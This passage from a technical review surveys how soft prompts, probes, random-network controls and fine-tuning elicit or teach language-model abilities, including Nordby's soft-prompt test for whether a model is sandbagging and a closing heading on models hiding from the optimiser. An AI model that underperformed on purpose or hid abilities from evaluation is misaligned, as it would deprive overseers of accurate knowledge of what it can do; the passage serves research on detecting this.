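Compared with the hand-written prompts, AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points on the easy facts but only 2.4 on the hard ones, so most of its apparent success came on facts that its tuning data could have supplied. Tuned vectors gained 34.1 points on the easy facts and 8.7 on the hard ones. The gain on the hard facts is the best evidence that the vectors also brought out knowledge the hand-written prompts had missed. For example, only the tuned vectors led BERT to predict that Francis Hagerup, a Norwegian politician, worked in Oslo.

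The split between easy and hard facts separates recall from learning imperfectly. BERT already encoded many of the easy facts, and some hard facts may follow from patterns that the three models did not capture. The hard set also contains few questions for which the most common answer is right, so a prompt that encourages that answer scores lower on it. On hard questions about membership of organisations, accuracy fell from 34.9% with the hand-written prompt to 14.0% with tuned vectors. Both tuned prompts led BERT to place Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica. With the hand-written prompt, BERT answered "Wales", which is true but counts as wrong because the expected answer is a continent.

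### Control tasks

The controls came from research on probes, small classifiers trained to read some property from a network's internal activations. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs, the activations may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have learned parts of speech from its own training data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same probe on a task that the network cannot have learned. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels in their data, so "dog" had the same label wherever it appeared. The probe can do well on this control task only by memorising the labels. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

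They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost anything, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

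A control task randomises the labels rather than the network, which is what a random-network control randomises. Hewitt and Liang's version would need changes to work on LAMA. Their probe can predict random labels in testing because the same words appear in training. LAMA tests facts that are not in the tuning set, so memorising random answers would not help.

Selectivity is also a subtraction and can mislead in the same way. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language because it always gives a word such as "love" the same label, although the word can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper suggested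 the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone. A network that represents each word distinctly makes arbitrary labels easier to memorise, so it may account for some of that success.

Researchers still use control tasks, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, presents as a baseline for probes. Some now design them to test for a particular shortcut. For example, the probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could have scored well just by detecting how far along a chain of reasoning a state was. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperformed it.

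### Random transformers that look interpretable

Untrained networks have also passed a test meant to show what a trained network has learned. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned collection. To check whether a feature means anything, researchers have a language model describe it, for example as "names of rivers", and measure how well the description identifies the text that activates the feature. They often treat high scores as a sign that the autoencoder has found concepts the original model uses.

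Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained such autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion weights) and on random versions of them. The random versions scored about as well as the trained ones in the larger models, but worse in the smallest. When the researchers replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise, the scores fell almost to chance. The test can therefore detect missing structure, but much of that structure comes from the text itself and passes through random layers.

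The features still differed. In the random networks, a feature tended to respond to one token or a few, whereas features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Results also depended on how the random weights were chosen. Weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than its actual starting weights did. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely including random baselines in such tests.

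### Counting what the model learns from tuning

Another approach is to measure how much information tuning has to add. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, distinguish eliciting a capability, which brings out structure already in the model, from teaching it, which adds structure the model lacked. Teaching should take much more information. They measure it as follows:

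excess description length = (loss on each new example before training on it, added up) − (number of examples × final loss on test data)

The result is in bits if the logarithms are to base 2. Suppose that two models each train on 1,000 yes/no questions and finish with a loss of 0.1 bits per question. The first model's loss is 1 bit on the first question, 0.4 on the second and 0.1 on all the others, so its excess description length is (1 − 0.1) + (0.4 − 0.1) = 1.2 bits. The second model's loss falls slowly and averages 0.5 bits, so its excess is 1,000 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 400 bits. Both models end up equally good, but the first needed much less information from the training data.

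If the labels are random, the excess is about zero, because memorising them does not help with new examples. But the measure also counts learning an answer format, which can look like a burst of new ability early in training, so Donoway and colleagues suggest scoring only the answer itself. The result also depends on the training method, so comparisons between models should use the same one.

Donoway and colleagues explain that one example can be enough if the model only has to identify which of its abilities to use. The answer to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example shows which is wanted. However, they go too far in claiming that a yes/no label can share more information with the underlying rule than the label's own entropy. A surprising label can rule out many possibilities, but a yes/no label provides at most one bit on average.

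The best support for the measure comes from an experiment in which the researchers controlled what the model already knew. According to Donoway and colleagues, first teaching a model a skill such as multiplication changed a later task from teaching to eliciting, and reduced the information that task needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, presented at ICML 2026, reports that when a model already had the ability, a few bits from one example were often enough to produce a large part of its best performance.

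### Adapting a model with thirteen numbers

Counting trainable parameters is simpler. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures the gap between a pretrained model's score and its score after full fine-tuning. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of this gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. For example, if full fine-tuning raised a model's score from 40% to 80%, closing half the gap would bring it to 60%.

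In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went further and designed a version of LoRA that can have as few trainable numbers as they like. It changes each weight matrix only along its strongest existing directions, and fixed random matrices convert the few trained numbers into a change for every layer. They tested it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

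| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | Training on worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

In reinforcement learning, the model tries each problem and is scored only on whether its answer was right. Morris and colleagues suggest that this works better with so few numbers because using worked solutions also trains the model to reproduce a lot of irrelevant detail, such as their exact wording. They propose that 13 numbers can be enough because the model already has the knowledge and only has to change its style, perhaps by writing longer solutions.

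The gain depends heavily on the starting score. In another set-up, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training, and training 13 numbers added only 3.6 points. They still raised its score on AMC23, a harder set of competition problems, from 30.0% to 54.5%. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, the small update may be helping the model recall familiar problems as much as drawing out a general ability to reason.

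### How much a few numbers can hold

A small number of parameters can hold a large amount of information. A real number can have infinitely many digits, so a single one could encode the answers to every question in a benchmark.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, which rules this out. Morris and colleagues used 16 bits for each of their 13 numbers, or 208 bits (26 bytes). An answer between 0 and 1,023 takes 10 bits, so the update could hold about 20 such answers. But it would have room for a short instruction such as "think step by step", which takes 18 bytes as plain text.

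For larger updates, the amount of training data may be a tighter limit than the size of the update. Five of Zhong and colleagues' vectors contain 3,840 numbers, which at 32 bits each could hold about 123,000 bits. But they tuned the vectors for each relation on 800 facts. If each answer carries 5 bits on average, tuning can store at most 4,000 bits of information about the relation in the vectors.

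In practice, trained parameters store much less information than their numerical precision allows. Donoway and colleagues report that methods such as LoRA start to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter when eliciting an ability, and at about 1 bit or more when teaching one. They have no theory that explains these values.

A small amount of information can also teach an easy task. Picking one word from a vocabulary of 30,000 takes about 15 bits, and picking "Antarctica" is enough for an untrained BERT to get 72% of the continents right. The prefix that turned a random Transformer into a good coin predictor had only 768 numbers. Evaluators therefore have to compare the amount of information in an update with the amount that a network that knew nothing would need for the task.

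An untrained copy can provide that comparison for LAMA and for coin flips. It would be useless for reinforcement learning on GSM8K, because a random network would almost never produce a correct answer and so would have nothing to learn from. In that case, the main evidence that the model already had the ability is the small size of the update.

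## Partly trained networks: abilities that ordinary prompts do not yet show

Tuning a prompt on an untrained copy shows what tuning can do with a network that has learned nothing. Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and these allow a finer comparison. If an intervention produces the right output at a checkpoint where ordinary prompts still fail, trying it on earlier checkpoints helps show how much the network contributed to that output.

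### Small blue circles

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise, to draw circles. Its prompts were numbers for the circle's colour and size, rather than text. The training data contained 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles. They tested the model on small blue circles, which were not in the training data, and used a separate classifier to judge the colour and size of the results.

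Park and colleagues define a model as capable of altering a concept such as colour if, for any class of images it saw in training, it can produce a class that differs only in that concept. It doesn't matter how someone gets the model to do this. The capability is hidden if a systematic intervention produces the right images but ordinary prompts do not.

Early in training, the prompt for a small blue circle produced something close to one of the training classes, such as a small red circle. Park and colleagues tried two interventions on successive checkpoints:

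- Overprompting asks for a purer blue than the training images contained. The training blue was greyish, with red, green and blue values of about (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), and the strongest prompt asked for (0.05, 0.05, 0.95).
- A latent intervention changes the vector h that the model computes from the prompt. It adds some of the direction for blue and subtracts some of the direction for large: h′ = h + α·h_blue − β·h_large.

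Both interventions could elicit the ability from about step 6,000 in all five training runs. With ordinary prompts, some runs reached nearly 100% accuracy at about step 8,000, a lag of about 2,000 steps, or a tenth of the 20,000-step training. The other runs kept failing on ordinary prompts and were not observed to catch up. The length of the lag therefore depended heavily on the random seed, the number that fixes a run's starting weights and other random choices.

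The lag also appeared in two other settings. In one, half the training prompts for red triangles left out the colour, and the model was then tested on drawing a blue triangle. Overprompting reached 100% after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. In the other, Park and colleagues trained a model on photographs of faces and tested it on women with hats, a combination missing from the training data. Ordinary prompts never worked in two million steps, but accuracy under the latent intervention rose at around step 500,000.

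### How much the interventions supplied

A definition of ability that allows any intervention is too broad, because under it Liu and colleagues' random Transformers would have almost every ability. Park and colleagues' interventions are far more limited, with no gradient descent and only a choice among five strengths of blue or 16 combinations of α and β, which is at most four bits of information. The same interventions failed before about step 6,000, so training must have contributed something essential by then.

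It is less clear that the whole ability was present. The model may have responded to colour too weakly, and a stronger prompt may have made up for this. A weak response to colour would still be a real change in the network, but a smaller one than being able to follow the original prompt.

Park and colleagues suggest that the rest of training mostly aligns the input with concepts the model has already separated. To test this, they moved the small prompt-encoding module from the final checkpoint into earlier ones. In some runs, this made ordinary prompts work at about the same point in training as the other interventions, but in others it did not. Even the successes are harder to interpret than those from overprompting, because the transplanted module contains the results of all the later training.

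*Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) followed up by analyzing simplified models mathematically. It explains why networks learn a concept sooner when it changes the images more, and why the error on unseen combinations can fall, rise and fall again. Diffusion models showed the predicted pattern. But the evidence about hidden capabilities still came mainly from small image models, and researchers have since looked for similar lags in language models.

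### Lags inside language models

The Pythia language models are useful for this work because they have many public checkpoints. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave the words "The keys to the cabinet" to Pythia-1B at training step 1,000 of 143,000. The model ranked "is" above the correct "are". When they kept the model's final internal vector but replaced its unembedding with the one from the end of training, "are" ranked above "is".

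The unembedding changed most between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. To test whether its development affects the lag, He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding. With a higher rate, the outputs caught up with the internal information sooner, and the final loss hardly changed. They trained only one model per setting, but the result suggests that part of the lag comes from the unembedding, the network's last step. A soft prompt can change the vectors that reach the unembedding but can't replace the unembedding itself.

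Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, show how easily an intervention can supply the answer. Their prompts listed six pairs of words, added some distracting words, and asked for the partner of one word. When Pythia-1.4B gave a wrong answer, they pushed its activations away from that answer and towards either the correct answer or the one that a probe read from the model's own activations. As a control, they also pushed the activations in a random direction.

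| Training step | Errors | Fixed with the correct answer as target | Fixed with the probe's answer as target | Fixed with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 8,000 | 298 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| 143,000 | 271 | 89% | 64% | 8% |

In the column for the correct answer, the researchers had to know the answer to choose the steering direction, so those results alone don't show that the model could match the pairs by step 8,000. When the probe's answers set the direction instead, steering at that step slightly lowered accuracy over all questions, from 25.5% to 23.8%. At the end of training, it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the benefit could have grown because the probe's answers improved or because the model became more responsive to steering, and their saved data can't separate the two.

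The stage at which a model becomes steerable also depends on the concept, as *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) reports. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for personality traits taken from very early checkpoints of Apertus-8B, another language model, could still steer the finished chat model. But most of the early directions for the trait "evil" had almost no effect.

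### Fine-tuning weaker checkpoints

Weight tuning can also make a task appear at checkpoints where prompting fails. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this to forecast when later models would succeed with ordinary prompts. They worked with checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a public family of language models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. On some tasks, accuracy stays at the level of guessing until the pretraining loss falls below a certain point, and then starts to rise. They modelled this as

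accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss, E is the loss at which improvement begins, B is the accuracy from guessing, and A is the rate of improvement. Fine-tuning on the task raised E, so weaker models began to succeed, and more fine-tuning data raised it further:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are fitted to the results. Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for prompting without fine-tuning.

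Snell and colleagues fitted this formula using only the 3-billion-weight checkpoints, which still scored at or near chance with ordinary prompts. They then checked the forecasts against the larger models. They also repeated the fit without the later checkpoints to see how far ahead the method works.

| Task | Error in the forecast of E | Furthest successful forecast, in training compute |
|---|---|---|
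| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 0.041 nats | 4.3 times ahead |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 0.022 nats | 3.9 times ahead |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 0.064 nats | 2.3 times ahead |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.003 nats | 1.9 times ahead |

The forecasts are less robust than the small errors suggest. Snell and colleagues drew two random samples for each amount of fine-tuning data. With only one sample per amount, the error on CommonsenseQA was 1.56 nats for one set of samples and 0.035 nats for the other.

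A successful forecast also doesn't show that the weaker models already had the ability. The amount of tuning data affects the result, as one would expect if fine-tuning teaches part of the task. Some of the gain is unrelated to the ability. Snell and colleagues attribute a general rise in the fine-tuned scores largely to models learning trivial features, such as which answer is most common, much as with BERT and the LAMA questions. They leave open whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out something already there.

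### The same training with a different seed

These forecasts assume that models in the same family become able to do a task at about the same loss. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that this loss can depend heavily on chance. They trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that mostly had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump because one run happened to fail and the next succeeded.

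Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with a trained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They randomised its last attention layer and output map, then continued training it on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture.

| MMLU share of the training data | Accuracy of the 80 models |
|---|---|
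| 5% | mostly near 0% |
| 10% | one cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| more than 20% | all around 25% or above |

Random guessing among the four options scores about 25%, so the models near zero were not producing valid answers. With the 10% mixture, the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B consistently reached about 25% or more.

The clusters also appeared in the loss on MMLU, which changes continuously, so they are not just an effect of marking answers right or wrong. The overall training loss, however, formed a single smooth cluster. Two models with nearly the same pretraining loss can therefore differ greatly on a particular task, which is a problem for Snell and colleagues' method because it uses pretraining loss to represent a model's strength. Zhao and colleagues also read the earlier fine-tuning results as a sign that small models may have the capacity for a task but see too few examples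 of it in pretraining. On that reading, fine-tuning teaches the task, and the hidden ability is the capacity to learn it.

### Attention patterns that appear abruptly

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for some of these jumps. The study used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size and 154 checkpoints per run. In one task, the model saw the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned this, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between seeds.

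The probability of the correct answer stayed very low, then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. At the same time, some attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on a few tokens. One head began to attend to the previous token, and another to the token the model should copy.

To test whether the attention patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues did the following:

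1. Run the first successful checkpoint on the prompt and record where each head attends.
2. Run the checkpoint just before it on the same prompt, but force one head to use the recorded pattern. Leave its values and all the other weights alone.
3. Repeat this for every head and find the 16 that raise the probability of the correct answer most.
4. Force all 16 patterns at once.

This recovered most of the jump. The earlier checkpoint could evidently process the information once its heads attended to the right places. However, forcing a head to attend to the 9 also reveals much of the answer, and the researchers chose the heads by their effect on that answer. The experiment also went back only one checkpoint. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart after the first thousand steps, so the experiment brought the ability forward by less than 1% of training.

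Each of these main tests used a single example. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several examples of the copying task, the jumps came at different times. The 16 most important heads also differed between examples, overlapping by 23% on average, compared with about 5% expected by chance. It may therefore be misleading to give a single point in training at which a model learned to copy.

Their synthetic tasks provide better evidence that attention holds learning back, because the right pattern is known. In one task, each output depended on eight of 16 input bits, and a small Transformer made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased its attention scores towards the right bits, the model learned the task in under 1,000 steps. Longer inputs made the patterns harder to find. It is an open question whether the same holds for complex abilities in large models, since all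 the Pythia models in the study had fewer than a billion weights.

### Tuning a soft prompt at every checkpoint

These results suggest a test for soft prompts. Petrov and colleagues proved that, within a layer, a prefix cannot change the relative attention a head gives to the content tokens. If a task needs a particular attention pattern among those tokens, a soft prompt should elicit the ability only after training has produced that pattern. Weight tuning should work earlier because it can create the pattern. Coin flips would be an exception, because random attention already provides the averaging they need.

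Snell and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment. On MMLU, they tuned continuous prefixes of length eight on the OpenLLaMA checkpoints, and compared them with full fine-tuning and LoRA:

| Method | Shift in the point where MMLU performance begins to rise |
|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt instead of none | no meaningful shift |
| Tuned prefix of length 8 | effectively none |
| LoRA, rank 1 | about as large as with full fine-tuning |

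The prefixes did improve the models that could already do the task, as one would expect if a prefix can only make better use of patterns already learned in training. Snell and colleagues also suggest that changing the weights may be necessary.

Another possible explanation is that the optimiser may have missed better prefixes. Longer prefixes, and prefixes tuned directly instead of through a small auxiliary network, made training less stable and generally gave worse results. Snell and colleagues didn't look at attention patterns, and nobody knows exactly which ones MMLU requires. The prediction is also less firm for deep networks, where a prefix can affect attention in later layers.

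No published experiment seems to have tuned soft prompts on successive checkpoints while tracking the attention pattern that the task needs. The Pythia models would suit such an experiment. At each checkpoint, researchers could tune a soft prompt and a LoRA update for copying, then test both on new sequences. The checkpoint at step 0 would be the random-network control.

The ten seeds would help most because, at the same training step, some runs have the copying pattern and others do not. If soft prompts worked only in the runs with the pattern, the amount of training could not explain the difference. If they also worked in the runs without it, they would have to be producing the behaviour in some other way, perhaps by redirecting attention in the later layers.

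## Counting soft-prompt tokens to measure how accessible a behaviour is

Tuning a soft prompt at every checkpoint would show when in training a change to the input alone can first produce a behaviour. For a finished model, Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposed measuring how accessible a behaviour is by counting the tuned vectors, or soft tokens, needed to produce it. The fewer soft tokens needed, the closer the behaviour is to what the model does by default. Nordby, an independent researcher, first described the idea in February 2024 on the forum LessWrong, under the name porby.

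An evaluator who tries several written prompts without success can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the prompts were bad. Nordby wanted a prompt search that used gradient descent and worked on almost any task, and a number that evaluators could compare between models. He also wanted the method to be of little use to attackers, which is true only while the developer keeps the weights private, because tuning requires them.

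### Conditional distance and saturation

Each token in an ordinary prompt narrows down what is likely to come next. A soft token does the same, but tuning packs as much useful information into it as the optimiser can manage. Nordby therefore uses the number of soft tokens as a stand-in for the amount of information the model has to be given. He defines conditional distance as

C(M, D, T) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) ≤ T

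L(M, D, n) is the loss of model M on examples of the task D after tuning a prompt of n tokens, and T is the loss that counts as success. If one token is enough to reach T, Nordby calls the behaviour "natural" to the model. If no number of tokens is enough, there may be no way to produce the behaviour through the input.

Many tasks have no obvious pass mark, so he mostly relies on conditional saturation, the point at which extra tokens stop helping. The formula printed in the paper takes the smallest n for which L(M, D, n+1) − L(M, D, n) ≤ ε, where ε is the smallest improvement worth counting. This has the two losses in the wrong order. A helpful extra token lowers the loss and makes the difference negative, so the printed formula would report saturation as soon as a token helped. The corrected form is

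S(M, D) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) − L(M, D, n+1) ≤ ε

### A worked example from chess

Most of Nordby's experiments used the Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million weights. For chess, he tuned prompts on records of online games, with moves written as pairs of squares such as e2e4. He then measured the loss on games from the following month:

| Soft tokens | Pythia-70m | Pythia-160m |
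|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.99 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 1.95 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 1.31 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 256 | 1.01 | 0.944 |
| 512 | 0.994 | 0.922 |
| 1,024 | 0.995 | 0.910 |

Suppose the threshold is a loss of 1.5. The shortest tested prompt that reaches it has 16 tokens for the 70m model and 4 for the 160m model. The true minimum could be anywhere from 5 to 16 for the smaller model and from 2 to 4 for the larger one, so the larger model might need anywhere from an eighth to four fifths as many tokens.

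The comparison also depends on the threshold. At a loss of 2.0 both models need one token, and at 1.0 they need 512 and 256. The larger model starts with a lower loss, so it needs a smaller reduction to reach either threshold. Its first soft token lowers the loss by 0.74, compared with 1.04 for the smaller model.

If we compare each soft-prompt length with the next one tested and set ε to 0.01, the 70m model saturates at 512 tokens, while the 160m model is still improving slightly at 1,024. Judged by saturation, chess is therefore less accessible to the larger model, which is the opposite of what the other measure shows.

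The step size also matters. The definition adds one token at a time, but Nordby tested 16 tokens and then 64. Over those 48 added tokens, the 70m model's loss fell by 0.20, an average of about 0.004 per token. At least one single-token step must therefore have lowered the loss by less than 0.01, so the definition, taken literally, would put saturation at 63 tokens or fewer instead of 512.

### What the prompted models could do

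Nordby tried several other tasks. These are the losses for the 70m model:

| Soft tokens | Repeat one token | Repeat nine tokens | Predict eight tokens ahead | Pathfinding | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 13.3 | 27.8 | 4.00 | 3.41 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 6.42 | 21.2 | 1.15 | 3.43 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 2.37 | 11.2 | 0.761 | 3.42 |
| 16 | 0.0002 | 1.16 | 10.0 | 0.678 | 3.42 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.005 | 9.75 | 0.638 | 3.41 |

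In the repetition task, the soft prompt came after a passage of ordinary text, and the model had to repeat a fixed string from then on. The longest string was "the great and terrible meowster jones". The passage did not contain the string, so the soft prompt had to supply it. Without a soft prompt, the loss on the one-token string was 19.1 nats, far worse than the 10.8 nats from guessing uniformly over Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens, because the model put most of its probability on continuations of the passage. One soft token cut the loss to 1.81, and four cut it almost to zero.

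Nordby takes this as a sign that the model has easily accessible machinery for repetition, and mentions induction heads. But a model can repeat one fixed token without copying anything, since it only has to give the same output at every position. A tuned prompt made the untrained BERT do much the same, giving the most common answer to every question. The nine-token string is a better test because the model has to track its position in the string. With one soft token, the 410m model produced jumbled pieces of the string, and with 64 it repeated the string cleanly.

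When predicting eight tokens ahead, the 70m model was only about 1 nat better than uniform guessing, even with 64 soft tokens. Nordby suspects the prompt may only have pushed the model towards common tokens. The loss had nearly stopped falling by 64 soft tokens, so a model can approach saturation on a task it still cannot do.

The pathfinding task gave the model an 8 × 8 grid drawn in text and required a list of moves from A to B. The first soft token accounted for 85% of the 70m model's total improvement. In a sample from that model, the moves had little to do with the grid, so the model had mostly learned the format. If each move is one token, guessing evenly among the four directions gives a loss of 1.39, not much worse than the model's 1.15. With 64 soft tokens, the 410m model produced one perfect route, including the wasted and invalid moves that the prompt asked for, but it also labelled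 a solvable grid unsolvable.

The chess results show the same problem on a larger scale. The 70m model's loss fell by two thirds, but even the best-scoring model, the 160m with 1,024 soft tokens, struggled to produce valid moves, and many of its games broke down into unrelated characters. Nordby suggests that the models may have no significant hidden chess ability, only components that tuning can repurpose to imitate the format of a game record. He allows that an ability might exist but depend on a different notation. He had to read the outputs to reach this view, because a count of 512 tokens could mean that the ability is hard to access or that it is absent.

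### Prompts produced by small networks

The chess and pathfinding prompts were also much larger than their token counts suggest. Nordby wanted to control these tasks with numbers, such as the two players' ratings or how many moves to waste, so for each soft token he trained a small network with 128 hidden units to turn the numbers into that token's vector. He calls the result a conditional soft prompt.

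For the 70m model, each of these networks has about 66,000 weights. The 512-token chess prompt therefore had about 34 million trainable numbers, nearly half as many as the language model. The language model receives only 512 vectors, or 262,144 numbers, for any given pair of ratings, but the trainable numbers had plenty of room to store patterns from the 28 million tokens of chess used in tuning.

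### Ordinary text and a chat model

Nordby also included a task on which soft prompts should not help. Pythia was trained to predict text from a collection called the Pile. If a soft prompt made a model much better at predicting the same kind of text, the model might be sandbagging, meaning that it normally predicts less well than it could. He found no such improvement. With 64 soft tokens, the 70m model's loss stayed at 3.41 and the 410m model's rose slightly, from 2.64 to 2.66. He thinks the small increases in loss seen with short prompts may come from noisy or incomplete training.

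This check is reassuring only about average performance. A model could have a hidden ability that matters in one passage out of a million, and revealing it would hardly change the average loss. Excess description length has the same limitation, since Donoway and colleagues show that structure learned on rare inputs contributes little to it.

Next, Nordby tried to undo a model's chat training. He used TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, and tuned prompts to make its chat version predict ordinary web text:

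| Soft tokens | Pretrained model | Chat model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3097 | 2.3342 | 0.0245 |
| 4 | 2.2916 | 2.3071 | 0.0155 |
| 64 | 2.2848 | 2.2935 | 0.0087 |

With 64 soft tokens on each model, nearly two thirds of the gap between the chat model and the pretrained model disappeared. A fair comparison requires giving the pretrained model a prompt too, because the web text differed from its original training data and the prompt helped it adapt. If only the chat model had a prompt, it would seem to overtake the pretrained model with just four soft tokens.

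The prompted chat model still switched to dialogue far more often than the pretrained one. Nordby points out that the tuning text contained few formatted dialogues, so it did little to discourage this. The model was also more likely to behave questionably in the role of an assistant. This is the most convincing case of elicitation among his experiments, because the model could certainly predict text before its chat training.

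### Larger models and fewer tokens

The idea of counting tokens came from a result by Lester and colleagues. They tuned prompts of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 tokens for each size of T5. The largest model did well with a single token, while most of the others needed more. All the models improved only slightly beyond 20 tokens.

Nordby's results mostly show the same advantage for larger models. With one soft token, the loss for repeating a single token was 1.81 in the 70m model, 0.177 in the 160m model and 0.158 in the 410m model.

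However, the size of a soft token varies between models. A token contains 4,096 adjustable numbers in the largest T5 model, eight times as many as the 512 in the smallest. In the chess example, the 16 vectors for the 70m model contain 8,192 numbers, and the 4 vectors for the 160m model contain 3,072. Measured in numbers instead of tokens, the difference shrinks from a factor of 4 to 2.7, even before counting the networks that produced the vectors.

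The amount of information a vector can usefully hold varies even more. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tuned a single vector until a frozen model could reproduce a given text from it. They used passages from books:

| Model | Longest text stored in one vector | Information supplied by the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 tokens | 396 bits |
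| Pythia-410M | 96 tokens | 431 bits |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 tokens | 793 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 tokens | 4,866 bits |

The last column gives the reduction in the text's log loss, so it excludes what the model could predict without the vector. One vector supplied about 12 times as much information to Llama-3.1-8B as to Pythia-160M. A larger model may therefore need fewer soft tokens because each one can supply more information, even if the behaviour is no closer to the model's default behaviour.

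The longest text also varied among models of similar size, from 128 to 512 tokens for those with roughly a billion weights. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that better pretraining helps a model use its input vectors.

Their results also suggest that Nordby's prompts were far below their information capacity. One vector could make Pythia-160M reproduce 65 tokens of random words, but Nordby's single soft token left the same model with a loss of 4.04 on a nine-token string. His task was harder in some ways, because the prompt had to work after any passage and keep the repetition going. Even so, the amount of information in the string cannot explain why one token was not enough.

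### Soft prompts instead of weight tuning

Nordby prefers soft prompts to LoRA and similar methods because changing a model's internal operation may introduce new abilities. He has the same objection to prefix-tuning, which sets values inside every layer. A soft prompt changes only the model's input, so it tests only what some input can make the model do.

Soft prompt tuning leaves a model's weights unchanged, which is an advantage for some purposes. A developer who wants to know whether any input could make a deployed model misbehave should test the same weights that users will have access to. Keeping the weights fixed is less helpful for finding out what a model has learned, because a tuned prompt can still produce new behaviour. For example, six tuned vectors made a Transformer with random weights predict coin flips almost optimally.

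Users also can't type soft tokens. Nordby writes that an ordinary prompt with a similar effect often exists in principle. But Bailey and colleagues (2023) found in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* that soft prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language. In the coin-flip experiments, none of the 64 hard prompts matched the soft prefix on the single coin. A conditional distance of one therefore doesn't mean that a user is likely to find the behaviour by chance.

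Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* instead treats soft prompt tuning as a kind of capability-specific fine-tuning, distinct from ordinary prompting. This fits the untrained-network results better, since soft prompt tuning and other fine-tuning both learn from examples of the task.

### Whether a model can hide from the optimiser

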